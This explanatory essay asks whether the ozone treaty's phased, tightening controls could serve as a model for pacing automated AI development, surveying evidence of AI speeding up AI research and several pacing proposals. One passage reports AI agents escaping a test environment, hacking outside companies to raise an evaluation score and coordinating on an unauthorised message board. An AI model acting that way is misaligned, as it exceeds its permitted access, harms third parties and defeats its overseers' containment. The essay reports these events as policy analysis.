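# Phased restrictions with exemptions for automated AI development: what the ozone treaty can and cannot teach

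## Automated AI development and the calls to slow it

Automated AI development is the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produce more capable AI systems. In 2023 it was little more than programmers pasting code from a chatbot into their editors. By the middle of 2026, AI was writing most of the code at Anthropic, one of the leading developers. Companies, lawmakers and critics had by then begun to argue about whether to limit the speed of automated development.

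The Montreal Protocol of 1987, the treaty on the ozone layer, is one possible model for limits on automated AI development. The states that joined it began with modest cuts in the chemicals that damage the ozone layer, tightened the cuts on a schedule and exempted essential uses. Whether any of that design applies to AI depends first on what AI research consists of and how much of it is already automated.

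### Building a frontier model

A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached so far. Its developers first gather an enormous body of text, code and images and remove duplicates and low-quality material. They then train a neural network on the remainder, mostly by having it predict the next fragment of text and adjusting its billions of internal numbers after each error. This takes a great deal of compute, the processing power used to train, test and run AI models. In a further round of training, the model attempts tasks such as fixing a bug, and a grader rewards the attempts that succeed. Staff test the result, and the developer often uses the new model inside the company (internal deployment) before releasing it to the public.

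Alongside this sequence, researchers do a great deal of trial and error. They test changes to the network's design, the mix of data or the training recipe on a small model, and use the ones that help in the next large run. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, divides the work into engineering (writing the code, running the machines, overseeing the training) and research (choosing experiments, interpreting them, deciding what to try next).

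AI now does a good part of the work of developing AI. Data filtering is a simple example: a developer can have an existing model grade samples of text for quality, train a small classifier that needs little compute on those grades, and run it over the whole collection. The change is most visible in coding. According to Anthropic, its model Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that the company merged into its codebase as of May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's typical engineer merged eight times as many lines of code a day as in 2024.

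Anthropic says the eightfold increase in lines of code is "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain in productivity, since lines measure quantity and not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent reported about four times the output they would have had with no AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has found that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them.

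AI models are improving rapidly at experiments with a fixed goal. Anthropic gives each new model the same test, which is to make code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach fourfold. The speed-up depends heavily on how inefficient the starting code is, so the results are useful for comparing models but are a poor guide to speed-ups in real training runs.

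Models had become decent at correcting a researcher's poor choice of what to do next, but were still well short of a good researcher at their best. Anthropic's researchers picked 129 moments from real work sessions at which a human had taken a wrong turn, showed models the work up to that point, and had a separate copy of Claude judge whose next step was better. The judge preferred the step suggested by the best model of November 2025 in 51% of cases, and Mythos Preview's in 64%. On 127 other moments, where the human's move was already strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

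Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of how well a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers, working for about a week, had closed roughly 23% of the gap between the worst and best possible results. The agents designed every experiment and closed 97% of the gap in 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of compute. But humans had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

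All of this is one company's account of its own product, and in places Claude is grading Claude. The direction of the trend is more useful than any one number.

### Recursive self-improvement as a matter of degree

If a model helps to build its successor, and the successor is better at helping, each generation could arrive sooner than the last. This loop is called recursive self-improvement. In its weakest form, a model speeds up human engineers a little. In a stronger form, AI does most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. In "full" recursive self-improvement, AI systems design and train their successors without human involvement.

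Anthropic's three scenarios for the future fall along this range. In the first, the trend stalls because scale does not produce research judgement, or because chips and electricity run short. In the second, which Anthropic believes is probably where things are heading, efficiency gains compound but humans keep setting directions. In the third, AI development becomes fully automated and available compute determines its pace.

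The meaning of "recursive self-improvement" varies even within a single company. In June Anthropic reserved the unqualified term for a system that autonomously designs its own successor, and wrote "We are not there yet". Three months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, its chief executive, Amodei (2026), used the same term for AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI, and wrote that this was starting to happen across the industry. The two statements are compatible because they refer to different degrees of automation. Anyone drafting a rule that applies "once recursive self-improvement begins" would have to specify which degree the rule covers.

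How much automated AI development would accelerate itself is disputed. The main reason for doubt is Amdahl's law, a principle from computing which says that when one part of a process speeds up, the parts that have not sped up come to set the overall pace. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become a bottleneck because Claude produces code in bulk. But Anthropic also points out that most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which is the kind of work its models now do well. On that view, an AI with mediocre taste in research problems could still speed up research a lot, because each human with good taste would be steering far more work.

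### What METR found at Anthropic

The best outside evidence comes from METR, whose staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic between August and October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a detailed summary of the findings, a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

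METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

The public part of the case rests on an index called AECI, Anthropic's version of a measure that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of AI models) into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025:

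| Analysis | Growth relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure in the last row: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looks only at publicly released models can still argue that the rate never changed, apart from a single jump at Mythos. That argument is much harder to defend once Anthropic's unreleased models are included.

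METR guesses that AI itself accounts for a majority, perhaps 80%, of the current acceleration. It is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause, and it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. It also reports that AI could not yet make highly significant, fully autonomous contributions to the most important parts of model training, although researchers at Anthropic spoke of "signs of life". *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR also saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year.

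Readers cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said the material could accelerate other developers. It also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached any conclusion. The published numbers alone, with a range that goes down to 1.1, are consistent with a fairly small effect. The confidence in a doubling comes largely from unpublished evidence that METR saw.

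The index measures performance on "well-specified tasks", which have clear answers, and METR calls the link to broader real-world ability uncertain. Many of the tests are also close to saturation, meaning that models score near the maximum and further gains stop showing. Two weeks later, a separate METR study of publicly available models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were growing fast and getting harder to measure.

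*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues in three steps that a doubling may be a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and saw only the public version.

1. A model's capability depends on its training compute multiplied by "compute multipliers", the improvements in method that get more out of the same compute. When two quantities multiply, their growth rates add. Suppose the two had been growing equally fast. To double the total rate with compute growing as before, the multipliers would have to grow three times as fast. Cotra's own estimate is 2.5 to 3 times, widened to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty in METR's figures.
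2. Finding new multipliers takes both researchers' labour and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery varies with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold speed-up requires four to nine times the labour.
3. Ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out, and they run out sooner when progress is fast. Sustaining the new pace therefore takes more labour still, which brings Cotra to roughly tenfold.

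Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, and Cotra notes that the two figures agree well. This is weak support, because people tend to overrate such gains. The second step also depends heavily on the weight given to labour. If that weight were one third instead of one half, the square would become a cube, and the requirement would be 8 to 27 times. Cotra calls the tenfold figure very uncertain. But if something like it is right, each better model multiplies research labour again, and a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Compute for experiments is the obvious limit, because AI researchers who think ten times faster still have to wait for their test runs.

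Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for this situation. The company meets it when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is plausibly the cause. Cotra judged in early November that Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. On November 10, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met the threshold, citing its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that catastrophic risk from its models of July 15 was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

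### How slowing became a live question

The idea of pausing AI had circulated since 2023 but gained little support among the companies that build it. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world would be better off with the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development, and that it expected to do so itself if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same.

On July 21, OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a locked test environment, reached the open internet and broken into at least two outside companies, as Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports. The companies included Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and Modal Labs. The agents were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity evaluation. A later investigation by METR found that about 700 agents had attacked Hugging Face over six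 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), and that about 1,200 had traded more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the breach had forced the company to pause its model training, and that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to adapt.

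The incident did little economic damage, and it was a containment failure, not a case of AI building AI. It still matters for automated development, because a developer that hands its research to many agents depends on them to stay within bounds when their work is being scored.

A week after the disclosure, on July 28, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, counts 1,224 signatures and says OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter. The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. According to MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026), they asked the US government to support international work on the technical and institutional tools needed to "deliberately pace" AI development once machines do much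 of it. They did not ask for a slowdown now. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes the tools as something to have ready in case slowing down ever becomes necessary.

Amodei went further in a September essay, arguing that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models because of the acceleration since the summer and the Hugging Face incident. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm as badly misaligned as OpenAI's but more capable could take over much of the internet's infrastructure, causing perhaps hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei writes that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about the dangers, but that safety researchers can learn from current models and could now use an extra year or two.

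Pacing in this sense means deliberately slowing the growth of capabilities without stopping it. Amodei proposes three steps, not necessarily in strict order:

- Each frontier company gives embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access, a continuing view of its training and safety practices. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
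- Democratic governments try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

In September, the middle step still had no numbers. A second essay, in November, added, among other things, a waiting period before a much stronger new model may help build the next one.

### Where the ozone treaty comes in

The companies have mostly looked to precedents other than the ozone treaty. Anthropic's example of a working verification regime is the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, an arms control agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union, and Amodei's model for embedded evaluators is the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The ozone treaty comes up less often, and at the margins of the debate. Aaron Scher has compared limits on AI with it in a talk, and Josephine Schwab has done so in a forum comment. The obvious objection, also raised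 in the forum discussion, is that ozone was an unusually easy problem.

The objection may well be right, but "easy" could mean several things, and AI need not differ from ozone on all of them. How far the treaty's design could work for automated AI development depends on what a schedule of limits could measure, which uses it could exempt, whether outsiders could verify compliance, whether developers have a substitute to switch to, and whether rival companies and countries would join.

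## How the ozone treaty tightened its controls step by step

In September 1987, governments meeting in Montreal agreed that industrialised countries would halve their production and consumption of five chemicals by the end of the 1990s. Those countries later had to stop making the chemicals for their own use by January 1996, and with a few exceptions they did. Governments made this change by revising the numbers in the treaty's schedule, in 1990 and again in 1992, without negotiating a second treaty.

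### How CFCs destroy ozone

The ozone layer is a region of the stratosphere, roughly 15 to 35 kilometres up, where ozone gas absorbs most of the sun's harmful ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, spray cans, foams and cleaning solvents because they do not burn, are barely toxic and react with almost nothing. In 1974, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland pointed out that this stability also made CFCs dangerous. Nothing in the lower atmosphere breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits them and frees chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, passes it to a free oxygen atom, and can then react with another ozone molecule. One chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules this way. Bromine, which comes from the halons in fire extinguishers, destroys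 ozone in the same way but more efficiently.

Ozone losses are far heavier over Antarctica. The Ozone Secretariat, the United Nations office that services the treaty, explains that a ring of strong winds, the polar vortex, traps very cold air there each winter and spring. Clouds form in the cold and amplify the reactions that destroy ozone.

CFCs also last a long time. CFC-12, one of the most common, survives for about a century, so only about 1% of the CFC-12 in the air breaks down each year. The amount in the air keeps growing until yearly emissions fall to that level, and in the 1980s they were several times higher. Analysts at the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that just to hold CFC concentrations steady, emissions would have to fall immediately by about 85%. A 50% cut spread over a decade would slow the build-up of chlorine but not stop it.

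### Weighted tonnes and the baseline

The 1987 list had eight chemicals in two groups, five CFCs and three halons. Each has an ozone-depleting potential, which is the damage a tonne of it does to the ozone layer compared with a tonne of CFC-11. The value is 1.0 for CFC-11 and CFC-12, 0.8 for CFC-113, and 10 for halon-1301. Multiplying a chemical's tonnage by this value gives weighted tonnes, which a government can add up across a group.

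TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009), a guide by the treaty's panel of technical experts, gives the formula for consumption: production plus imports minus exports. Suppose a country makes 100 tonnes of CFC-11, imports 10 tonnes of CFC-113 and exports 20 tonnes of CFC-11:

| Item | Tonnes | Weight | Weighted tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 produced | 100 | 1.0 | +100 |
| CFC-113 imported | 10 | 0.8 | +8 |
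| CFC-11 exported | 20 | 1.0 | −20 |
| Consumption | | | 88 |

If this is the country's baseline, the past level from which required cuts are counted, a 20% reduction means it must cut 17.6 weighted tonnes, leaving 70.4. The treaty lets the government choose how. It could give up CFC-113 entirely, which removes 8 weighted tonnes, and take the other 9.6 from CFC-11. Or it could keep all its CFC-113, perhaps because its electronics factories have nothing else to clean circuit boards with, and take the whole cut from CFC-11. But it cannot make up for missing its CFC limit by cutting halons, because each group has its own limit.

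A separate limit applies to production. In the example, the country could make no more than 80 weighted tonnes after the same 20% cut.

"Consumption" in this sense measures new supply rather than use of the chemical. A repair shop could keep filling refrigerators from old stock or recycled CFCs for as long as these lasted, and TEAP notes that parties needed no permission for this. This definition made bookkeeping easier. Because CFCs were made in a fairly small number of chemical plants, a government could calculate its total from plant and customs records, without tracking millions of refrigerators and spray cans.

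The baseline year for the first eight chemicals was 1986. That year had ended before the parties signed, so most companies could not get a larger allowance by raising output. The Soviet Union, however, won a clause that let it count factories already under construction.

### The compromise of 1987

The Americans and the Europeans opened the talks far apart, according to *Ozone Diplomacy* (1991) by Richard Benedick, who led the American delegation. The United States proposed an early freeze followed by staged cuts of as much as 95%, with regular reviews of the science. The European Community wanted a cap on production capacity. European plants were running below capacity, so their output could have kept growing under such a cap.

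The Community's rules from the early 1980s had the same weakness. The Council of the European Communities' *91/690/EEC* (1991), a Community decision, describes those controls as "of limited effect" and notes that they covered only CFC-11 and CFC-12.

Each side's position suited its own industry. The United States had banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, and its manufacturers had come to prefer an international limit because they feared another round of rules that would bind only them. European companies still sold large amounts of CFCs for sprays and exported a large share of what they made. The Europeans wanted to limit only production. The Americans objected that this would lock in Europe's position as an exporter and leave importing countries short if European plants kept their reduced output for customers at home. Neither side gave way, so the treaty limits both production and consumption.

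By the spring of 1987 the Community had shifted its position to a freeze followed by a 20% cut. The final text required a freeze from mid-1989, a 20% cut from mid-1993 and a 50% cut from mid-1998, roughly midway between the two sides' positions.

Several features made the halving easier to agree to than its size suggests. It was eleven years away. Europe could achieve much of the early reduction by changing the propellants in spray cans, since alternatives already existed. The parties had also promised to review the controls from 1990 onwards, so governments that thought the science was exaggerated and governments that wanted deeper cuts could both hope to change the terms later.

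However, the *Montreal Protocol* as signed made it harder to weaken the schedule than to keep it. The 50% cut would take effect automatically unless a two-thirds majority of the parties, representing two-thirds of consumption, decided otherwise. Neither the United States nor the European Community could have stopped it alone.

The evidence in 1987 was also thinner than people tend to remember. Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had reported the ozone hole in 1985, after finding that springtime ozone over their station had fallen by more than a third. But nobody had yet established the cause, and some scientists thought the weather was responsible. The negotiators agreed to set the hole aside and work from computer models, which predicted serious ozone losses decades later if CFC use kept growing.

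### Changing the schedule without a new treaty

An adjustment changes the cuts, the dates or the weights for chemicals already on the list, and it binds every party. An amendment changes the treaty itself, most often by adding chemicals, and binds only the states that ratify it.

Under Article 2.9, the Secretariat sends a proposed adjustment to all parties at least six months before the meeting that will decide on it. The parties first try to reach consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, two-thirds of those present and voting can adopt the proposal, and the parties that voted against it must also comply. The adjustment enters into force six months after the United Nations notifies the parties. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), a copy of the official text, the parties agreed the first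 adjustments in London on 29 June 1990, and these entered into force on 7 March 1991, a little over eight months later.

Under the 1987 rule, the two-thirds majority also had to represent at least half of all consumption, so the biggest users could block a decision if they acted together. The London Amendment, in the Ozone Secretariat's text, replaced the consumption requirement with separate majorities of developing and industrialised countries. Every tightening so far has passed by consensus, without needing either rule. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026), on the Bangkok talks, mentions that a vote would have been the first in the treaty's history. The threat of a vote may still have encouraged compromise.

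Some adjustments change only a single number. One of the *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*, in 1995, replaced "three point one" with "two point eight". The figure is a percentage of past CFC consumption that helped to set each industrialised country's ceiling for hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the first generation of substitutes for CFCs. The change lowered the ceiling in all of those countries without any parliament having to vote on it.

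Amendments are much slower. The newest, adopted in Kigali in 2016, had 173 ratifications by July 2026, Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports, compared with 197 for each of the earlier ones. A state that joined the treaty accepted in advance that later meetings could cut its allowance for any chemical on the list to zero. Its only way out was to leave the treaty, which it could do after four years and with a year's notice.

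Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls at least every four years, with the help of expert panels. There are now three panels: one for atmospheric science, one for the effects of ozone loss on health and the environment, and the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP). TEAP works through committees, whose subjects in 2009 included refrigeration, foams, halons, medical products and the pesticide methyl bromide. Many committee members are engineers from the companies that use the chemicals.

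A scientific assessment takes years to prepare. For the newest one, second drafts were due by the end of January 2026, according to the timetable from NOAA, the American atmospheric agency. Outside reviewers read these drafts in late April, and every cited paper had to be accepted by a journal by 1 June. The panel then met in Geneva for a week in July to settle the summary.

### What the parties knew each time they tightened

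The first new evidence came on 30 September 1987, two weeks after the signing, when scientists announced the first results from flights into the ozone hole. They had flown instruments from southern Chile in August and September and found that ozone dropped steeply where chlorine monoxide, which forms when chlorine attacks ozone, rose. In March 1988, a panel of more than a hundred scientists under NASA reported that ozone had also thinned by 1.7 to 3% between 1969 and 1986 over the northern middle latitudes, where most people in industrialised countries live.

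The first assessments under Article 6 followed in 1989. The science panel concluded that even if every country obeyed the 1987 limits, chlorine in the atmosphere would at least double over the next century. Closing the ozone hole would require lowering chlorine from three parts per billion to about two, and no partial cut in CFCs could do that. The technology panel reported that industry could cut the five CFCs by at least 95% by 2000. The next year in London, the parties set 2000 as the end date.

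In 1991, the science panel found for the first time that ozone at middle latitudes was falling in spring and summer as well as in winter. People spend more time outdoors in spring and summer, and the sun is stronger. TEAP judged that industrialised countries could give up virtually all CFCs between 1995 and 1997. In Copenhagen in 1992, the parties brought the end date for CFCs forward by four years.

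| Meeting | Cuts in CFCs from 1986 levels (industrialised countries) | Full phase-out |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Freeze from July 1989, 20% from July 1993, 50% from July 1998 | None |
| London, 1990 | 50% from 1995, 85% from 1997 | January 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | 75% from 1994 | January 1996 |

Developing countries had later deadlines and reached phase-out in January 2010. After a phase-out, the parties could still permit small amounts for essential uses such as asthma inhalers.

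The parties also added chemicals to the list of controlled substances. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin, they added ten more CFCs and two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform, in London. In Copenhagen they added HCFCs, methyl bromide and a group of bromine compounds. These additions mattered as much as the earlier dates, because the science panel's target for chlorine could not be met while carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform remained uncontrolled.

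### Diplomacy or engineering

Historians disagree about why this happened. Benedick's *Ozone Diplomacy* mainly credits statecraft. In its account, governments took a precautionary step before they had proof because the American delegation pressed for strong controls, UN Environment Programme head Mostafa Tolba kept the talks moving, and scientists and diplomats worked unusually closely together.

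Edward Parson, in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003), gives more weight to the technical panels. Governments had argued about CFCs for a decade with little result, partly because only the industry knew which uses it could give up, and it had every incentive to be pessimistic about them. After 1987, companies that used CFCs knew they would have to make cuts and wanted help. They sent engineers to the panels, who solved problems together and told the parties, with some authority, how fast each use could end. Each round showed that larger cuts were feasible, and the parties then adopted them.

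The dates of the later steps support Parson's account. The science explains why the parties wanted to eliminate CFCs, but it does not by itself explain the deadlines they chose. The London deadline of 2000 was the year the technology panel had named, and the Copenhagen deadline of 1996 was within the range TEAP had given.

Parson's mechanism does less to explain the 1987 treaty, because the panels did not exist then. They were set up under Article 6 of that treaty, which Benedick helped to negotiate. The two accounts fit together fairly well if diplomacy produced the first step and the panels made the next ones possible. Anyone copying the design would then need both diplomacy and panels, because governments would not tighten a modest first agreement unless a trusted body could work out what the regulated companies were able to give up.

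Accounts also differ on how much the ozone hole influenced the talks. Negotiators formally excluded it, and Benedick accepts that it did not decide the outcome. Karen Litfin argues in *Ozone Discourses* (1994) that it influenced the talks anyway, by making a precautionary deal seem reasonable to people who did not yet know what had caused the hole. This is hard to settle because the agenda is poor evidence of what worried the negotiators. If Litfin is right, the weak first step of 1987 depended more on a visible shock than the official record suggests.

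### Controls on the substitutes

Companies replaced many CFCs with HCFCs, which do a small fraction of the damage but still contain chlorine. The parties had capped HCFCs in 1992, with an end date of 2030 for industrialised countries. In 2007 they sped up the cuts by adjustment and brought the developing countries' phase-out forward from 2040 to 2030. Research by Guus Velders and colleagues, published that year, had shown that the treaty was also doing a great deal to limit global warming, since CFCs and HCFCs are strong greenhouse gases. This gave governments a second reason to move faster. Developing countries may still use an average of 2.5% of their baseline each year until 2040 to service existing equipment, and in 2025 delegates decided to leave that allowance unchanged.

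The next substitutes, hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), contain no chlorine and do not harm ozone, but they too are powerful greenhouse gases. Velders and colleagues projected in 2009 that, without controls, HFC emissions in 2050 could have a warming effect equal to 9 to 19% of that year's carbon dioxide emissions. HFCs were not on the list of controlled substances, so the parties could not restrict them by adjustment. The Kigali Amendment of 2016 added them and weighted each by its effect on the climate instead of on ozone. It also lets the parties revise those weights by adjustment (text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment Montreal Protocol Substances Deplete Ozone Layer*, 2024).

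As in the earlier schedules, the cuts deepen in steps. Most industrialised countries began with a 10% cut in 2019 and must reach 85% by 2036. According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026), almost all parties have met their first targets, and world production and consumption of HFCs peaked in 2023 and fell in 2024. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that the amendment will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100. The treaty's executive secretary, Meg Seki, has given a figure of up to 1°C, but that includes warming avoided through more efficient cooling equipment.

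The substitutes show a limit of the step-by-step approach. By the time the parties had phased out one family of chemicals, industry had invested in the next, which the parties then had to restrict as well.

### The recovery of the ozone layer

Seki told the November 2026 meeting of the parties that 99.5% of ozone-depleting substances had been phased out, the Ozone Secretariat reports. The atmosphere is responding much more slowly because CFCs released earlier remain in it. By the 2022 assessment, chlorine in the lower atmosphere had fallen 11.5% from its 1993 peak and bromine 14.5% from its 1999 peak, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *UN Says Ozone Layer Slowly Healing, Hole to Mend by 2066*. Levels in the Antarctic stratosphere peaked around 2000 and have since fallen about a third of the way back to what they were before the ozone hole appeared.

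The 2022 assessment is the latest that the science panel has published in full. It projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if current policies stay in place, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The full report of the 2026 assessment is due at the end of this year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

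The size of the ozone hole in a single year is weak evidence of the long-term trend. The 2025 hole was among the five weakest since 1992. WMO (2026) puts its greatest shortfall of ozone at 36.7 million tonnes, against an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. The 2026 hole, at about 25 million square kilometres, was the seventh largest by area since satellite records began in 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes this mainly to an unusually strong polar vortex, and notes that ozone concentrations inside the hole stayed higher than in the worst years of the early 2000s. The parties tied their cuts to tonnes of chemicals. If they had tied them to the size of each year's hole, the weather would have moved their targets up and down.

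Even the treaty's count of controlled tonnes leaves out feedstocks, the chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. The parties left them out because they assumed that only 0.5% would escape and that production would decline, as Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*. The researchers project that 3.6% will escape between 2024 and 2100 if nothing changes. That could delay the ozone layer's recovery at middle latitudes by 6 to 11 years, according to the International Institute of Refrigeration's summary, *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*. The parties discussed controls on feedstocks in 2025 and postponed a decision.

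## The case for limits that start small and tighten

Some people who want to slow automated AI development would begin much as the ozone negotiators did, with a modest limit that someone has the power to tighten later. An outline for a law by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a blog post by Anna Wang about how long a company should test a new model before putting it to work, both published in November 2026, give detailed versions of this approach.

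### Amodei's outline for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes five principles for American legislation. They would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, according to the summary in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026).

- Risk assessment: a company must assess the dangers each time it starts to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
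- Testing and auditing: government agencies, or organisations they license, test the models. The government can block a release, a training run or an internal deployment that presents an unacceptable risk.
- Embedded evaluators: the outside assessors of the September essay become a legal requirement.
- A speed limit: a company must wait before it uses a much stronger new model to improve later ones.
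- Pacing: the government blocks models that pass set capability thresholds without matching gains in safety and security.

Auditors would also stage mock cyberattacks to see how well a company guards against theft of its models' weights, the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, as Deutscher (2026) reports in *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts*.

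Of the five, only the speed limit would start small and could grow. The wait would be "set at perhaps 60 to 90 days initially" (quoted in Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*), and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially.

Amodei settles on a waiting period because recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. Companies have for years used models for mundane jobs, such as making the arithmetic on their chips more efficient, but Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of full recursive self-improvement and that any company would be reckless to try it. A ban on particular kinds of work would have to draw a line somewhere between the two. The waiting period draws the line by the model's age instead, although somebody would still have to decide which work counts as improving a later model.

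Suppose a company finishes training a model on March 1, and the model is a much better researcher than the one before it. With no rule, the new model can start work on its successor that day. Under a 60-day wait, the staff and the older model continue the research without it until April 30, and the same delay applies to each later model. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, the part of a nuclear reactor that keeps the chain reaction from running away. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) quotes this comparison and estimates the total delay at about four months.

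Amodei calls a general pause "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI, that the technology has large benefits, and that companies can build it safely if they make the right choices. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe the last point was false.

The worry about authoritarian states also restricts how far the limit could tighten. According to Parekh, Amodei estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of China. Each extension of the wait would use up some of that lead. Unless China accepted a similar rule, the agency would eventually face the same objection Amodei raises against a pause.

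### What Anthropic has adopted so far

Anthropic will wait 14 days, rather than 60 to 90, after training a model that advances the frontier before it uses that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. It will do this "as an experiment", as quoted in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). It can use the model for safety and security work from the first day. Anthropic may lengthen the wait over time, but nobody outside the company can make it do so.

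Fourteen days is short even for ordinary safety testing. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations, according to *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*. METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for four weeks before its release in August 2025 and spent three of them on active testing.

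Anthropic has separately postponed pretraining (the long first stage in which a network learns from text) for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. The company will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress on safety by then. Amodei said that no safety or security incident prompted the decision, according to The Straits Times in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). The delay freed staff to work on security and monitoring, and they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in the company's internal systems. Parekh adds that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security, that more than 100 others are following, and that the company has paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve.

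The delay postpones one training run, once, while other research continues. The 14-day wait applies to every new frontier model and restricts what the company may do with it after training. A regulator could tighten the wait step by step, but not the delay.

### Wang's rising waiting period

Wang's post came out on November 11, nearly three weeks before Amodei's essay, and gives Wang's own views and not an employer's. Wang (2026), in *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, starts from a simple rule: a company must test a new model for a minimum period before using it internally. The rule would work like this:

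1. During training, the developer regularly saves checkpoints, copies of the model's weights at a given moment.
2. It computes a hash of each checkpoint it wants to use and files this with an auditor. A hash is a short fingerprint of the exact weights. If a single weight changes, so does the hash, which lets the auditor check later which model the company filed without ever holding the model.
3. For a set number of calendar days after the filing, staff may use the checkpoint only for safety testing.
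4. When the time is up, the company may put it to work.

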